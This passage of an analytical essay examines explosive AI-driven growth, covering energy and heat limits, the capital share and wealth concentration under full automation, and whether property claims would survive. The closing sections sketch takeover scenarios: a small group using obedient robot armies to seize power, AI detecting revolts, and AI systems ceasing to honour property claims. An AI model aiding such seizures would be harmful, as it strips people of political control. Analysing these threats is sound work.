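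Murphy then supposes that half the economy depends on physical resources when energy use stops rising, and that total output still grows tenfold per century. The physical half would be 5% of the economy after a hundred years and 0.5% after two hundred. Food, energy and materials would be almost free. He finds this absurd because people need them and their supply would be fixed, so one rich person could buy all of it and raise the price. If physical goods never fell below a quarter of the economy, total output could at most double after energy growth ended. That would take about 30 years at 2.3% growth, but under three years at 30%.

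Murphy admits that his figure of a quarter is arbitrary. Economists can also object that farming once employed a large part of the American workforce and now produces less than 1% of American GDP, although people need food as much as ever. But farming's share of the economy shrank because food became plentiful, while Murphy describes a world in which the supply of essentials can no longer grow. His argument is strongest if other goods are poor substitutes for physical ones. If people would happily accept better medicine or a richer virtual world instead of a second house, the physical share could fall much further than he allows.

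He also notes that efficiency has limits. Electric motors already turn 80% to 90% of their energy into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the physical limit. Computing has much more room for improvement. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and Naudé accepts that current AI uses far more. In an economy where AI did most of the work, efficiency might therefore improve more than Murphy's examples suggest. At 30% growth, though, a tenfold improvement in energy efficiency would delay the heat limit by only nine years.

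Abbot and Malani are more hopeful, but they study ordinary growth. Between 1965 and 2020, world output per person grew by 1.73% a year and population by 1.54%, while output per unit of energy rose by 1.2%, so energy use grew by 2.07% a year. If efficiency kept improving at that rate and population stopped growing, output per person could rise by 1.2% a year without using more energy.

They then estimate how much energy a growing economy would need at different rates of technological progress. In their model, population and output keep growing at historical rates, and rising energy use makes up for any shortfall in technological progress. The result depends on β, a parameter for how quickly ideas become harder to find. When β is 2.5, the median across the industries that Bloom and colleagues studied, the economy reaches the heat limit in less than a century. It takes just under 200 years when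 β is 1.1 and more than a thousand when β is 1.0. When β is 0.9, the economy never reaches the limit.

The result is this sensitive because energy plays a small role in the model. Abbot and Malani estimate that energy earns about 2% of world income, and their production function has an elasticity of one between inputs. If technology falls 1% short, the economy needs about two thirds more energy to produce the same output. The model implies that nobody can predict the date of a heat limit from ordinary growth trends. It is less reassuring about explosive growth, because technology would then have to improve many times faster than it ever has to keep energy use flat.

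Partial energy savings would still help. If energy use grew two thirds as fast as output, as it has lately, output growth of 30% would mean energy growth of 20%. The economy would then reach 1,200 TW in 22 years instead of 16, and its output would have grown more than 350-fold. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) predicts much the same pattern, in which superintelligence first loosens resource limits and faster growth then uses up the gain.

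### Land, copper and other fixed inputs

An input that earns a small share of income today can still become a severe bottleneck. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of substitution between that input and everything else. Suppose landowners and mine owners together receive an illustrative 5% of income, and the supply of land and minerals is fixed. The table shows what happens when every other input grows a hundredfold.

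| Elasticity between land and minerals and everything else | Output, as a multiple of the start | Income share of land and minerals afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 84% |
| 1 | 79 | 5% |
| 2 | 91 | 0.5% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output can never rise more than twentyfold, a limit it would reach in about 11 years at 30% growth. By then the owners of land and minerals would receive nearly all the income. At an elasticity of 2, land and minerals would become almost irrelevant. Their low share of income today is therefore weak evidence of how much they would matter after explosive growth.

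Better technology can loosen the limit that land sets on growth, because people can build taller instead of using more land. Abbot and Malani find that the world's use of land grew by only 0.07% a year between 1960 and 2016, while output per unit of land grew by 3.85%. By the end, the world produced about eight times as much from 4% more land. They estimate that, relative to energy's share of income, land's share fell by 1.83% a year, while aluminium's rose by 2.25% and copper's by 0.65%. They infer these shares from the quantities used and assume that relative prices stayed the same, which is doubtful for land in cities. The record also covers only growth of about 3% to 4% a year, and in an explosion output per unit of land would have to rise roughly eight times as fast.

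Solar power would compete for some of that land. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* claims that sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times current energy use. This assumes 500 watts of sunlight per square metre and panels that convert more than half of it. The Earth absorbs only about 240 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. At that average, panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight would have to cover about 12% of the oceans to supply the same amount of energy. That may be physically possible, but it would require an enormous amount of construction on open water.

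Copper shows how a mineral shortage might develop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that its solar expansion would need about 20 billion tonnes, three times the 6.6 billion in known and likely deposits. Those deposits would last about 260 years if the world mined 25 million tonnes a year, but only 16 years if mining grew from that level by 30% a year. Ordinary rock contains far more copper. The expansion would need about 0.015% of the paper's figure for copper in the Earth's crust (the paper says 15%, which is a thousand times too high). But ordinary rock holds only about 60 grams of copper per tonne, so miners would have to crush about 330 trillion tonnes of it. Recycling and substitutes such as aluminium would reduce that amount.

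With enough energy, people can extract most elements from poor ores, so many shortages of materials eventually become shortages of energy. The economist Robert Solow once wrote that the world "can in effect get along without natural resources". But *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* argues that even recycling takes energy, and that the rate at which nature renews its resources sets an upper limit on growth.

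Fuel would probably not be the first limit on growth. At current rates of use, the coal, oil, gas and uranium in Nachtrieb and Smith's estimates would last about a thousand years, but if use grew 30% a year, they would run out in 21. Deuterium, a form of hydrogen in seawater that could fuel fusion reactors, would last about 86 years even at that growth rate, and an economy powered by fusion would overheat the Earth long before it ran out.

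### Industry in space

Moving industry off the Earth would remove its waste heat from the planet. Abbot and Malani note that people would not have to move with it. Computing is the easiest work to relocate, because its results can be sent back by radio. SpaceX has applied to launch a constellation of AI data centres. Beaming solar power down from space would not solve the problem, because that energy would still end up as heat on the ground.

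Space also offers far more energy, since only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output reaches the Earth. After 35 years of 30% annual growth in energy use, an economy would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and after 117 years it would need the Sun's entire output. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, also consider expansion to other stars. By their formula, the economy would have to spread faster than light about 12 years later to keep growing at this rate, so even an entire galaxy would add little time.

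Cooling and construction in space would remain difficult. In a vacuum, a machine can lose heat only by radiating it, and a data centre using a gigawatt would need about a square kilometre of radiator at room temperature. If the economy had reached 1,200 TW on Earth and then put all further growth into space, it would have to add 360 TW there in the first year, 18 times what the world uses now. A large space industry would therefore have to exist well before waste heat became a problem on Earth.

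### A limit on duration

The physical limits are far enough away to allow explosive growth to begin, and the main obstacle in the early years would be the speed of construction. If energy use rose in step with output, the first year of 30% growth would need about 6 TW of additional power. The Earth could easily shed the extra heat, but the world currently adds only about 0.4 TW a year, so builders would have to work 15 times as fast.

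Erdil and Besiroglu think fundamental physical limits are "very unlikely" to block explosive growth, by which they mean a 1% to 10% chance. They calculate that the Earth could in principle support enough computation for 10^17 virtual workers, and that energy use could rise a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. They base the energy figure on available sunlight and leave out waste heat, which would cause serious warming after an increase of about sixtyfold. Even a sixtyfold increase would allow 16 years of 30% annual growth with no improvement in energy efficiency. Physics therefore does not rule out explosive growth, but on Earth it could last a few decades at most, unless output could keep rising without more energy.

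## Wages, the capital share and the concentration of wealth

A few decades of explosive growth could change who receives most of the world's income. In developed countries, the capital share has historically stayed between 20% and 40%, and workers have received the rest. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay published in December 2025, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would push the capital share towards 100% and then concentrate wealth further with every generation. Trammell is the economist who surveyed growth models with Korinek, and Patel is a podcaster. Their claim that income would move from workers to owners is better supported than their claim about which owners would end up with it.

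### How extra machines change the split of income

Capital income is the number of machines times what each one earns, and labour income is the number of workers times the wage. When there are more machines per worker, each machine earns less relative to a worker. How much less depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, written here as ε. If machines per worker rise by 1%, a machine's earnings fall by about 1/ε percent relative to the wage, so the ratio of capital income to labour income changes by

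1 − 1/ε percent

At an elasticity of 0.5 the ratio falls by 1%, and at an elasticity of 2 it rises by 0.5%. Suppose the capital share starts at 30% and machines per worker double. The share then falls to 18% if the elasticity is 0.5 and rises to 38% if it is 2.

Trammell and Patel compare capital to water in a desert. If all the owners of oases dig new ones, the price of water may fall so far that they earn less in total despite selling more, and the people who drink the water gain. With an elasticity below one, saving by the rich limits its own effect on inequality because it raises wages and lowers the return on everyone's capital. With an elasticity above one, each new machine lowers the earnings of the others only slightly, so owners' income can outgrow wages for as long as they keep investing.

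### Piketty's reading of the past

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate because the return on capital exceeds the economic growth rate, and that only strong redistribution or shocks such as large wars interrupt the process. His account requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one, and he believed that it had been above one for centuries.

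Most of the evidence is against him. Trammell and Patel cite a 2019 review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the American economy. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, as an elasticity below one would predict. The history of invention also points this way. An economy with a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could each do a worker's job would gain ten times as much from making the robots 1% more efficient as from doing the same for the workers. Inventors have long tried mostly to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input.

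Piketty's main evidence comes from Britain and France, where capital relative to output and the capital share were both lower in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since. With an elasticity below one, the capital share should have been higher when capital was scarcer. But both countries regulated capital heavily then, which would have reduced its earnings whatever the elasticity. The economist Matthew Rognlie also argued in 2014 that the pattern reverses after excluding housing and correcting for depreciation and the changing price of capital goods.

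The American capital share has recently risen to as much as 44% in business outside farming. This could be an early effect of automation or the result of changes in accounting rules. In a 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago cited research in which the labour share has not fallen when accounting rules are held constant.

Full automation would be a bigger break with the past if Piketty was wrong about that past than if he was right, because it would remove a force that had kept inequality from compounding, which in his account never existed.

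### From wages to ownership

Trammell and Patel argue that if machines can do every kind of work, or substitute closely enough for it, extra machines will no longer need workers to operate them. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour would then rise above one, so investment would raise the capital share, and each household's income would come to depend almost entirely on what it owns.

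Wealth is far more unequal than income. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to 0.75. The highest income Gini they find for any country in any year is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

The rich own more of the assets that would gain most. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, or owe more than they own. Real estate makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer 50%, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to the production of chips, robots or energy. Land for solar panels and factories might become valuable, but homeowners have little of it relative to the value of their houses. The price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Company shares are more likely to gain, but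 the richest 1% of American households hold 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorer half hold 1%, which implies a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for share ownership.

Differences in saving would then widen these gaps. In an AK economy growth depends on saving, so anyone who saves a larger fraction of her income than average owns a growing share of the capital. Her share grows faster when returns are high. Suppose two owners each start with $1 million and earn 30% a year. One reinvests 90% of the return, so her wealth grows by 27% a year, and the other reinvests 60%, so his grows by 18%. After 20 years she has $119 million and he has $27 million, so she has about 4.3 times as much. At a return of 5%, the same saving habits would leave her with only 1.3 times as much.

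The rich may also earn higher returns. Some investments, most importantly young private companies, are open only to people who can put in large sums and pay for expert advice. The share of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute this rise to the growing importance of know-how and other assets that outsiders struggle to value. If both owners in the example reinvested 90% of their returns, but one earned 33% and the other 30%, the first would be about 1.5 times as rich as the second after 20 years.

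This part of the argument is weaker, and Trammell has since qualified it. In the interview with Patel, he said that investing in the whole economy is already fairly easy and will probably become easier, despite the recent rise of private firms. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon, and thought AI could reduce the cost of the disclosures public companies must make.

How much risk people take also affects who ends up with the wealth. Suppose an investment triples the money in it half of the time and loses everything the rest of the time. Someone who puts in all her wealth every year has an expected gain of 50% a year, but a 99.9% chance of being ruined within ten years. If she followed the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, she would put in a quarter of her wealth each year, and her wealth would typically grow by about 6% a year. Trammell and Patel point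 out that, if everyone saves at the same rate and can choose the same investments, people who invest in roughly this way eventually own almost everything. Their claim is about the distant future, and many lucky gamblers could be richer than these investors in the meantime.

Great fortunes have rarely lasted so far. Imas notes that rich industrialists have usually spent their money or founded libraries. Trammell answers that some owners always wanted to keep accumulating, but they died before they could take over the economy, and their heirs or foundations spent the money. Longer lives, or trusts that heirs cannot break, would remove that obstacle, provided the law still enforced the owners' claims. Nobody yet knows how many owners would want to keep accumulating, but Trammell's argument holds even if there are only a few.

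### What would happen to pay

A shrinking labour share need not lower average pay, which equals the labour share times output per worker. If the labour share falls from 60% to 6%, average pay stays the same if output per worker rises tenfold, doubles if it rises twentyfold and halves if it rises fivefold. If output per worker grew by 30% a year, the labour share could fall by about 23% a year without reducing average pay, compared with about 3% a year if output per worker grew by 3%.

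*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) summarises Korinek and Suh's scenarios for the arrival of human-level AI as cases in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse during the transition. Models of this kind usually contain two opposing forces. Abundant machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, which raises wages, but automation also takes tasks away and leaves more people competing for the rest.

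The first force works alone when firms add machines without learning to automate anything new. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2 and machines per worker grow by 30% a year for 20 years, the labour share falls from 70% to 14%, but wages rise nearly fivefold. At any finite elasticity, more machines of the same kind raise wages. Wages fall when new technology lets machines take over human tasks faster than investment raises the value of the remaining ones.

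In the long run, wages may depend on the price of computing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. He divides this work into bottleneck tasks, without which growth would stall, and supplementary tasks, which growth can do without. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck tasks, while people may keep some of the supplementary ones. Output then depends on computing power and labour in a simple way, which can be written as

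Y = B × (Q + q × L)

where Q is the amount of computing power, L is the number of workers, q is the computing power needed to do one worker's job, and B is what a unit of computing power produces. A worker earns B × q, the value of the computing power that could replace her. If Q grows to nine times q × L, labour receives 10% of income, and if it grows to 999 times, labour receives 0.1%. The wage is the same in both cases.

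Whether that wage would be higher or lower than today's depends on very uncertain quantities. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, an AI worker costs about $15,000 in hardware and electricity. An owner who wanted a 30% return and wrote off a third of the cost each year would charge about $9,500 a year, so no employer would pay a person more for work that the machine did equally well. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computation, the ceiling on wages is $95,000. Better software would lower the ceiling by reducing the computing each job needs. More profitable uses for computing would raise it, and there is some sign of this already. According to Patel, Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, although much better chips had become available.

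People could still have jobs in this economy. Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo thinks machines may never take over much of today's work, because owners of computing power will have more important uses for it, such as reducing threats to human survival. The economics podcast Justified Posteriors discusses a case in which real wages rise while labour's share of income collapses, because computing drives growth and people still pay one another for work they prefer humans to do. High employment would therefore be a poor indicator of labour's share.

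Workers could fare worse during the transition than before or after it. Machines that cost only slightly less than the people they replaced would put those people out of work while barely increasing total output. Trammell considers this unlikely to last, since machines able to replace so many people would probably also make output grow quickly. Imas is more worried about slow displacement. American telephone operators gradually lost their jobs to automatic exchanges between 1920 and 1940, and many ended up in worse-paid work, but the country never treated it as an emergency.

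### Paying for a human

The labour share could stay high if people want other people to do certain things for them. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for products that buyers value more because a human took part. These include performances but also ordinary work such as medicine. A computer might make the diagnosis and fill in the insurance forms, while patients still pay extra for a doctor to explain the result.

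In one of Imas's experiments, people bid real money for an art print, and they bid more when a person had made it than when AI had. When Imas told bidders that there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell sharply and the price of the AI-made one did not change. He takes this as evidence that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. An experiment with prints cannot show how much people would pay for human teachers or financial advisers if machines did the job better.

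The effect on the labour share could be very large in either direction. Suppose people spend 10% of their money on human services and the rest on machine-made goods, which then become a hundred times as plentiful while the supply of human services stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, the share spent on human services rises to 92%, because people soon have enough of everything else. If the elasticity is 2, that share falls to 1%. Imas says that economists lack the data to estimate such elasticities.

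Trammell accepts that either outcome is possible. He points out that automation has never been complete, even where it looks most advanced. In American computers and electronics, for example, capital earns only about half of the income, counting suppliers. If machines ran the whole supply chain, their products might become so plentiful that buyers would value another unit at almost nothing.

He still expects labour's share to fall, because machines also make new kinds of goods. An economist in Mongolia around 1400 might have predicted that once people were rich enough to have all the horses, yoghurt and tents they wanted, they would spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people found thousands of new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. A forecast based on today's products can fail in the same way. The example does not rule out Imas's case, however,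 because spending on services in general has grown a great deal as food and manufactured goods became cheaper.

Investment also limits the relational sector. A customer may want a human barista, but a firm building a power station has no reason to prefer human builders. In the manufacturing example, physical growth of 30% a year required the economy to reinvest at least 42% of its output, even when AI doubled the productivity of its machines. If machines produced all of those investment goods, labour could receive at most 58% of income, even if consumers bought only human services. Trammell also expects that the people who save the most will be those who never tire of accumulating capital. Their preferences would eventually determine what the economy produces, and they would mostly buy machines.

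If machine prices fall fast enough, capital could multiply physically without earning much in terms of the things people want. For example, if one robot can build a hundred robots in a year but the price of a robot falls by 99%, the owner can buy no more ballet tickets than before. As Trammell told Patel, many growth models leave out this possibility because they assume that a unit of output can always become either one unit of consumption or one unit of capital.

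### How far the capital share could rise

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may raise the capital share but doubts that it would reach 100%. He argues that this would require either perfect substitution between capital and labour or capital that outgrows labour forever. He expects accumulation to stop when another machine no longer earns enough to cover its depreciation and compensate savers for waiting. The capital share might then settle at 70% or 80%.

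In his account, rapid progress also makes this limit harder to avoid, because a chip loses value when a better one appears as well as when it wears out. If a machine loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return on top, it has to earn 33% a year. Capital can grow without limit only if returns stay above that level however many machines exist. A shortage of land or energy could eventually push returns below it.

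An economy can grow by 30% a year through investment only if its capital earns at least 30% a year after depreciation, because it cannot reinvest more than it earns. Albrecht's objection is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that explosive growth would last. Even temporary explosive growth could shift most income to the owners of capital. The table shows this for a capital share that starts at 30% and machines per worker that grow by 30% a year.

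| Elasticity between capital and labour | Capital share after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 51% | 71% | 86% |
| 2 | 61% | 86% | 96% |
| 4 | 75% | 96% | 99% |

Falling machine prices hurt people who already own machines, but unlike ordinary wear, they also make the next machine cheaper to buy, so they need not slow the growth in the number of machines. Perfect substitution would not make labour worthless, contrary to Albrecht's claim. In Restrepo's formula, people and computers are perfect substitutes, yet workers still earn the value of the computing power that could replace them.

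Trammell and Patel clarified in January 2026 that in their scenario capital is abundant and machines could produce everything people value. Wages would not have to fall to zero, and people might still work and even be paid very well. This brings the two sides closer on wages, but Albrecht still considers a labour share near zero an extreme case and wants policy to focus on the decades before it.

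Competition among AI companies is another reason to expect the gains to be shared more widely. Imas contrasts electricity, whose benefits went mostly to its users, with social media, whose profits went mostly to the platforms. If free AI models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, AI's benefits could also go mostly to its users. Trammell and Patel similarly note that railways enriched the people who shipped goods more than the people who built the lines.

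Competition removes economic rent but leaves the normal return on capital. If a hundred firms rented out identical robots, none could charge a monopoly price, but the owners would still receive income from the robots. Customers would gain from low prices in proportion to what they could spend, so those who had lost their wages and owned no capital would gain little. Competition can therefore prevent a few AI companies from taking most of the gains, but capital owners as a group could still take them.

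Albrecht's last objection is that a tax on capital could reduce wages. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they invest less until the return before tax rises enough to compensate them. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn less. Trammell and Patel agree that such a tax would slow growth but still regard it as necessary for limiting wealth inequality. The two sides partly disagree about the aim, since Albrecht is concerned with what workers earn and Trammell and Patel with how wealth is divided.

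### Poor countries

Full automation would also weaken the main way poor countries have grown richer. Trammell and Patel note that, on average, the poorest countries have grown faster than the richest for about 75 years. A poor country has many workers whose labour produces little, and it can raise their output quickly by importing existing machines and methods. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021 that this advantage disappears when machines can replace labour. If factories needed no workers, companies would have no reason to move production to countries where wages are low.

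Countries' relative incomes would then roughly follow the capital they owned at the start. If one country owned twenty times as much capital per person as another, and that capital grew by 30% a year in both, the ratio would stay at twenty while the gap in dollars also grew by 30% a year.

Natural resources could help some countries. American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil. Trammell and Patel doubt that resources would help poor countries much, because they earn only about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of the deposits, including about half of those in South Africa. That share of income could still grow to most of the world's income if resources proved hard to replace. Trammell and Patel accept that it would eventually approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels filled the Earth, though they expect this to take a long time.

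Imas is more hopeful about a scenario in which free AI models spread quickly. Poor countries might skip a stage of development with AI, much as mobile banking is now more common in Nigeria than in Germany. Access to AI would help their people and machines produce more, but it would not give them a share of the machines elsewhere. Trammell puts more weight on owning foreign assets early. At a 30% annual return, $1,000 becomes $190,000 in 20 years, so even small savings could make a poor household rich in absolute terms. Poor countries would still own a tiny share of the world's capital, and households with no savings would gain nothing this way.

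### Heirs and trusts

Within countries, inheritance would replace work as the main source of wealth. Today, most people start with little, save from their wages and live on their savings in old age. Their savings also fund machines and buildings that raise the wages of the next generation. Trammell and Patel compare this to a poor country catching up with rich ones, and they expect both processes to end for the same reason. If work paid almost nothing, a young person could come to own capital only through a gift, a bequest or a grant from the state.

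A child's wealth would then depend on how much her parents owned, how much of it they passed on and how many siblings she had. If parents spent everything, their descendants could not regain that wealth by working. Longer lives could create large wealth gaps between generations, as parents' fortunes grew at high returns while their children waited to inherit.

Charities and family trusts would face no such gap. American law generally requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, which limits their growth when returns are low. But a foundation that earned 30% in a year and spent 5% of the assets it held at the start would still grow by 25%. In *Dos Capital*, a critical reply, the blogger thezvi objects that AI capable of all this would probably also cure ageing, so the very rich might never leave an inheritance. If they kept their fortunes, wealth would be even less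 mobile.

### Whether relative inequality would matter

A person could own a tiny fraction of a vastly richer world and still live better than anyone does now. The blogger thezvi would accept a life with a thousand times his present wealth and no ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He sees nothing wrong with such a gap if everyone has plenty and can enjoy it in safety. He cites a recent review in *Nature* of many studies, which concluded that economic inequality does not in itself mean poor well-being or mental health. Those studies cover today's societies, where most adults can still earn a living by working.

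This view depends on everyone being far richer, which growth alone does not ensure. Someone without capital whose work had lost its market value would have no income, however cheap goods became. Supporting such people would be affordable, because if the world produced ten times as much as it does now, 5% of output would equal half of today's output. But they would depend on other people's willingness to pay, and thezvi agrees that some redistribution or charity would be essential.

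Wealth is also a misleading measure of how people live. In the example of the two owners, the thriftier one is richer from the first year onwards but spends less than the other for nearly 19 years. The economist Tom Holden argues for this reason that inequality in consumption is what matters. A billionaire who reinvests everything in power stations uses up little that others could have consumed.

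Patel disagrees. According to thezvi, he thinks vast inherited wealth would be hard to justify even if everyone else had a real income of $10 million a year, because in a fully automated economy the owners would have done nothing to earn it except start rich and save. Relative wealth would also still determine who gets things in fixed supply, such as the most beautiful beaches.

Political power is the more serious concern, and thezvi accepts it as a good argument against his own view. Rich people can pay for election campaigns, buy news organisations and bribe officials. Raising everyone else's income does not cancel this influence, because the richest can always outbid them. Workers today can strike, and governments need their taxes and their service in the army and police. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to weaken this leverage, and want capital to be widely owned so that ordinary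 people keep some say over laws and resources.

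## Whether existing property claims would hold

Owners would receive most of the income from an automated economy only if everyone else kept respecting their property claims. Trammell and Patel assume this when they project how unequal the world could become. Their projection includes no "wealth shocks", such as the large wars that broke up fortunes in the past. They suggest that AI might make the world stable enough to prevent such shocks.

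The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that the projection also needs several assumptions the essay never states. People must remain the main holders of capital and stay in control of their investments, and others must respect their claims indefinitely, even claims to whole galaxies. He accepts that extreme inequality follows from these assumptions but sees little reason to expect them to hold. He also finds it odd that an essay calling for heavy taxes on wealth assumes property claims will be respected, since he considers such taxes the mildest way of not respecting them.

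Even a small yearly risk of losing property adds up over long periods. An owner with a 1% chance each year of losing everything has an 18% chance of losing it within 20 years and a 63% chance within a century. At 2% a year, the chance within a century is 87%. Forecasts about who will own the world's wealth in the 22nd century therefore depend on property being far more secure than it was in most countries during the 20th century.

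An owner could lose her claim if a government or a small group with an automated army took it, if newer firms outgrew hers, or if AI systems stopped honouring it.

### What protects property now

A deed protects a house only because courts recognise it, police enforce the courts' rulings, and most people obey without being forced. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, though Congress may still tax it. But this protection depends on the people who make and enforce the law. The political scientist Barry Weingast pointed out that a government strong enough to protect property can also confiscate it.

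In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi uses the example of Alaska, whose non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war over it. He thinks they refrain mainly because a seizure would make every other owner in the country fear being next, and the economy would collapse.

Citizens are also protected because the state depends on their work, taxes and military service. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this dependence restrains even unelected governments, since soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

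Owners' third protection is that they can stop investing, move their money abroad or take their expertise with them.

Under full automation, courts could continue to protect property as before, at least on paper. The state would largely stop needing workers and soldiers, and its revenue would come from machines and their owners. Investors' power to withdraw would partly grow, because they could move new investment abroad faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and begins to reinvest all her returns in one of them. At a 5% return, she needs about ten years to have twice as much there as in the other, and at 30% less than two. But her expertise would no longer protect her, because AI could run a seized factory as well for its new owner as it had for her.

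### Expropriation by a state

Owners who contribute neither work nor knowledge would be easy targets for expropriation, especially if most voters had lost their wages. The closest historical match is Japan's land reform under American occupation. Between 1946 and 1950, the government bought all the farmland that absentee landlords rented out and most of what resident landlords rented out, and sold it to the tenants. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from about 46% to about 10%. Japan's new constitution promised just compensation, but the government paid fixed prices that lost most of their real value to inflation. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that these prices were just.

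The landlords resembled the owners of self-running machines because farming could continue without them. The constitutional guarantee did little for them once they had lost political support. But they were weaker than the owners of an AI economy would be, because they could not move their land abroad and they faced an occupying army that wanted them gone.

The results of nationalising oil have depended heavily on who could run the assets. When Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951, the company withdrew its staff and Britain organised a boycott. Iranian production fell from about 240 million barrels in 1950 to about 11 million in 1952. A coup backed by Britain and the United States followed in 1953, and foreign companies returned the next year. Saudi Arabia took over its oil industry more carefully. It acquired 25% of Aramco from the American owners in 1973 and the rest by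 1980, paid for the shares, and kept the Americans' technical help, and production continued.

In an AI economy, a government with capable AI of its own would be in a position more like Saudi Arabia's than Iran's, but a government that depended on a foreign developer that could switch the systems off might be in Iran's position.

The usual reply is that seizure destroys more than it gains. Assadi cites War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, which nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. By 1921 Russian industry produced about a third of what it had in 1913. Civil war caused part of the fall, but Lenin still gave up the policy. Such a mistake would do more damage when growth is fast. If fear of confiscation reduced growth from 30% to 25% a year, the economy after 20 years would be less than half the size it could have been.

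This reply assumes that the economy still needs private investors. In a footnote, Trammell and Patel point out that a state owning all the capital would not have to plan production centrally, because AI managers could compete, try out new products and respond to prices. The state could reinvest the profits itself. The Bolsheviks failed partly because they had nothing to replace the owners and traders they removed, and a government with advanced AI might not have that problem.

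### Whether democracy would outlast labour

Whether property claims held would depend as much on who controlled that state as on what it could do. According to thezvi, voters who kept real control while inequality became extreme would tax or confiscate the largest fortunes. If voters lost control, those fortunes would depend on the goodwill of whoever had gained it.

Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, because the state would no longer need to reward hard work and because people see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. A democracy could take a large part of capital income without setting a precedent for violating personal rights in general.

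It is harder to say whether democracy would last. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that it spread because industrialisation gave economic power to masses of workers who could easily organise. If strikes and unrest can stop the factories, an elite may prefer to share power. In 2021, Ben Garfinkel applied this argument to AI, suggesting that if workers lose their economic power, they may also lose their political power.

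States that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial test. Kulveit and colleagues use them as their main example of governments that need little from their citizens. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and it does not need to tax its people, who then have less reason to demand a say. Michael Ross found in 2012 that oil-producing states were about 50% more likely than others to have autocratic governments. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had disputed the causal link in 2011. They followed individual countries, some as far back as 1800, and found no sign that growing dependence on oil or minerals made them less democratic.

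Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil wealth has harmed democracy only since about 1980, after governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s and began collecting profits that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, oil wealth does this harm when the state itself controls the money. A government that funded itself from AI profits would also control the money itself.

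Oil states still employ human soldiers, police and officials, so a state that automated these jobs could depend far less on its people than any oil state does. But most oil states were not established democracies when the oil money arrived. Norway was one when it found its large offshore fields in 1969, and it has remained one. The evidence that oil revenue helps autocrats stay in power is therefore stronger than the evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies.

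Trammell and Patel think people could keep their influence without being useful. They say real power can come from being necessary for production or from being able to destroy it, and AI might spread the second kind widely, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build. They want societies to deliberately design a form of leverage milder than threatening the world with a virus, much as people whose jobs no longer keep them fit go to the gym.

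A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied to Trammell and Patel in a comment on their essay, arguing that biological weapons kill people but do little harm to a state that runs on machines. If ordinary people could threaten the state this way, its rulers would have a reason to watch them more closely or to want fewer of them. The co-author added that AI could detect a revolt before it began. Trammell and Patel show that usefulness is not the only source of power, but they do not identify any leverage that would work against an automated state and that such a state would tolerate.

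Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution could itself weaken citizens. If people lived mainly on payments from the state, the state would have economic power over them, and they would lose the power they had over it as taxpayers. They also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, so that a loss of influence in one area speeds up losses in others. They admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that these all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

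### Seizure by a small group

Existing property claims might not survive a coup, and advanced AI could make coups easier. Coups have always needed many people, because plotters have to win over officers, who have to bring their soldiers with them, and any of them can refuse or reveal the plot. If each participant has a 1% chance of giving the plot away, a conspiracy of 1,000 people has almost no chance of staying secret, while a conspiracy of ten has a 90% chance. An army of robots that obeyed a few commanders would let a group that small seize power, and it could then redistribute the world's property as it liked. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers of rapid progress. It recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries in advance, because agreements to share power may be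 possible only before anyone has it.
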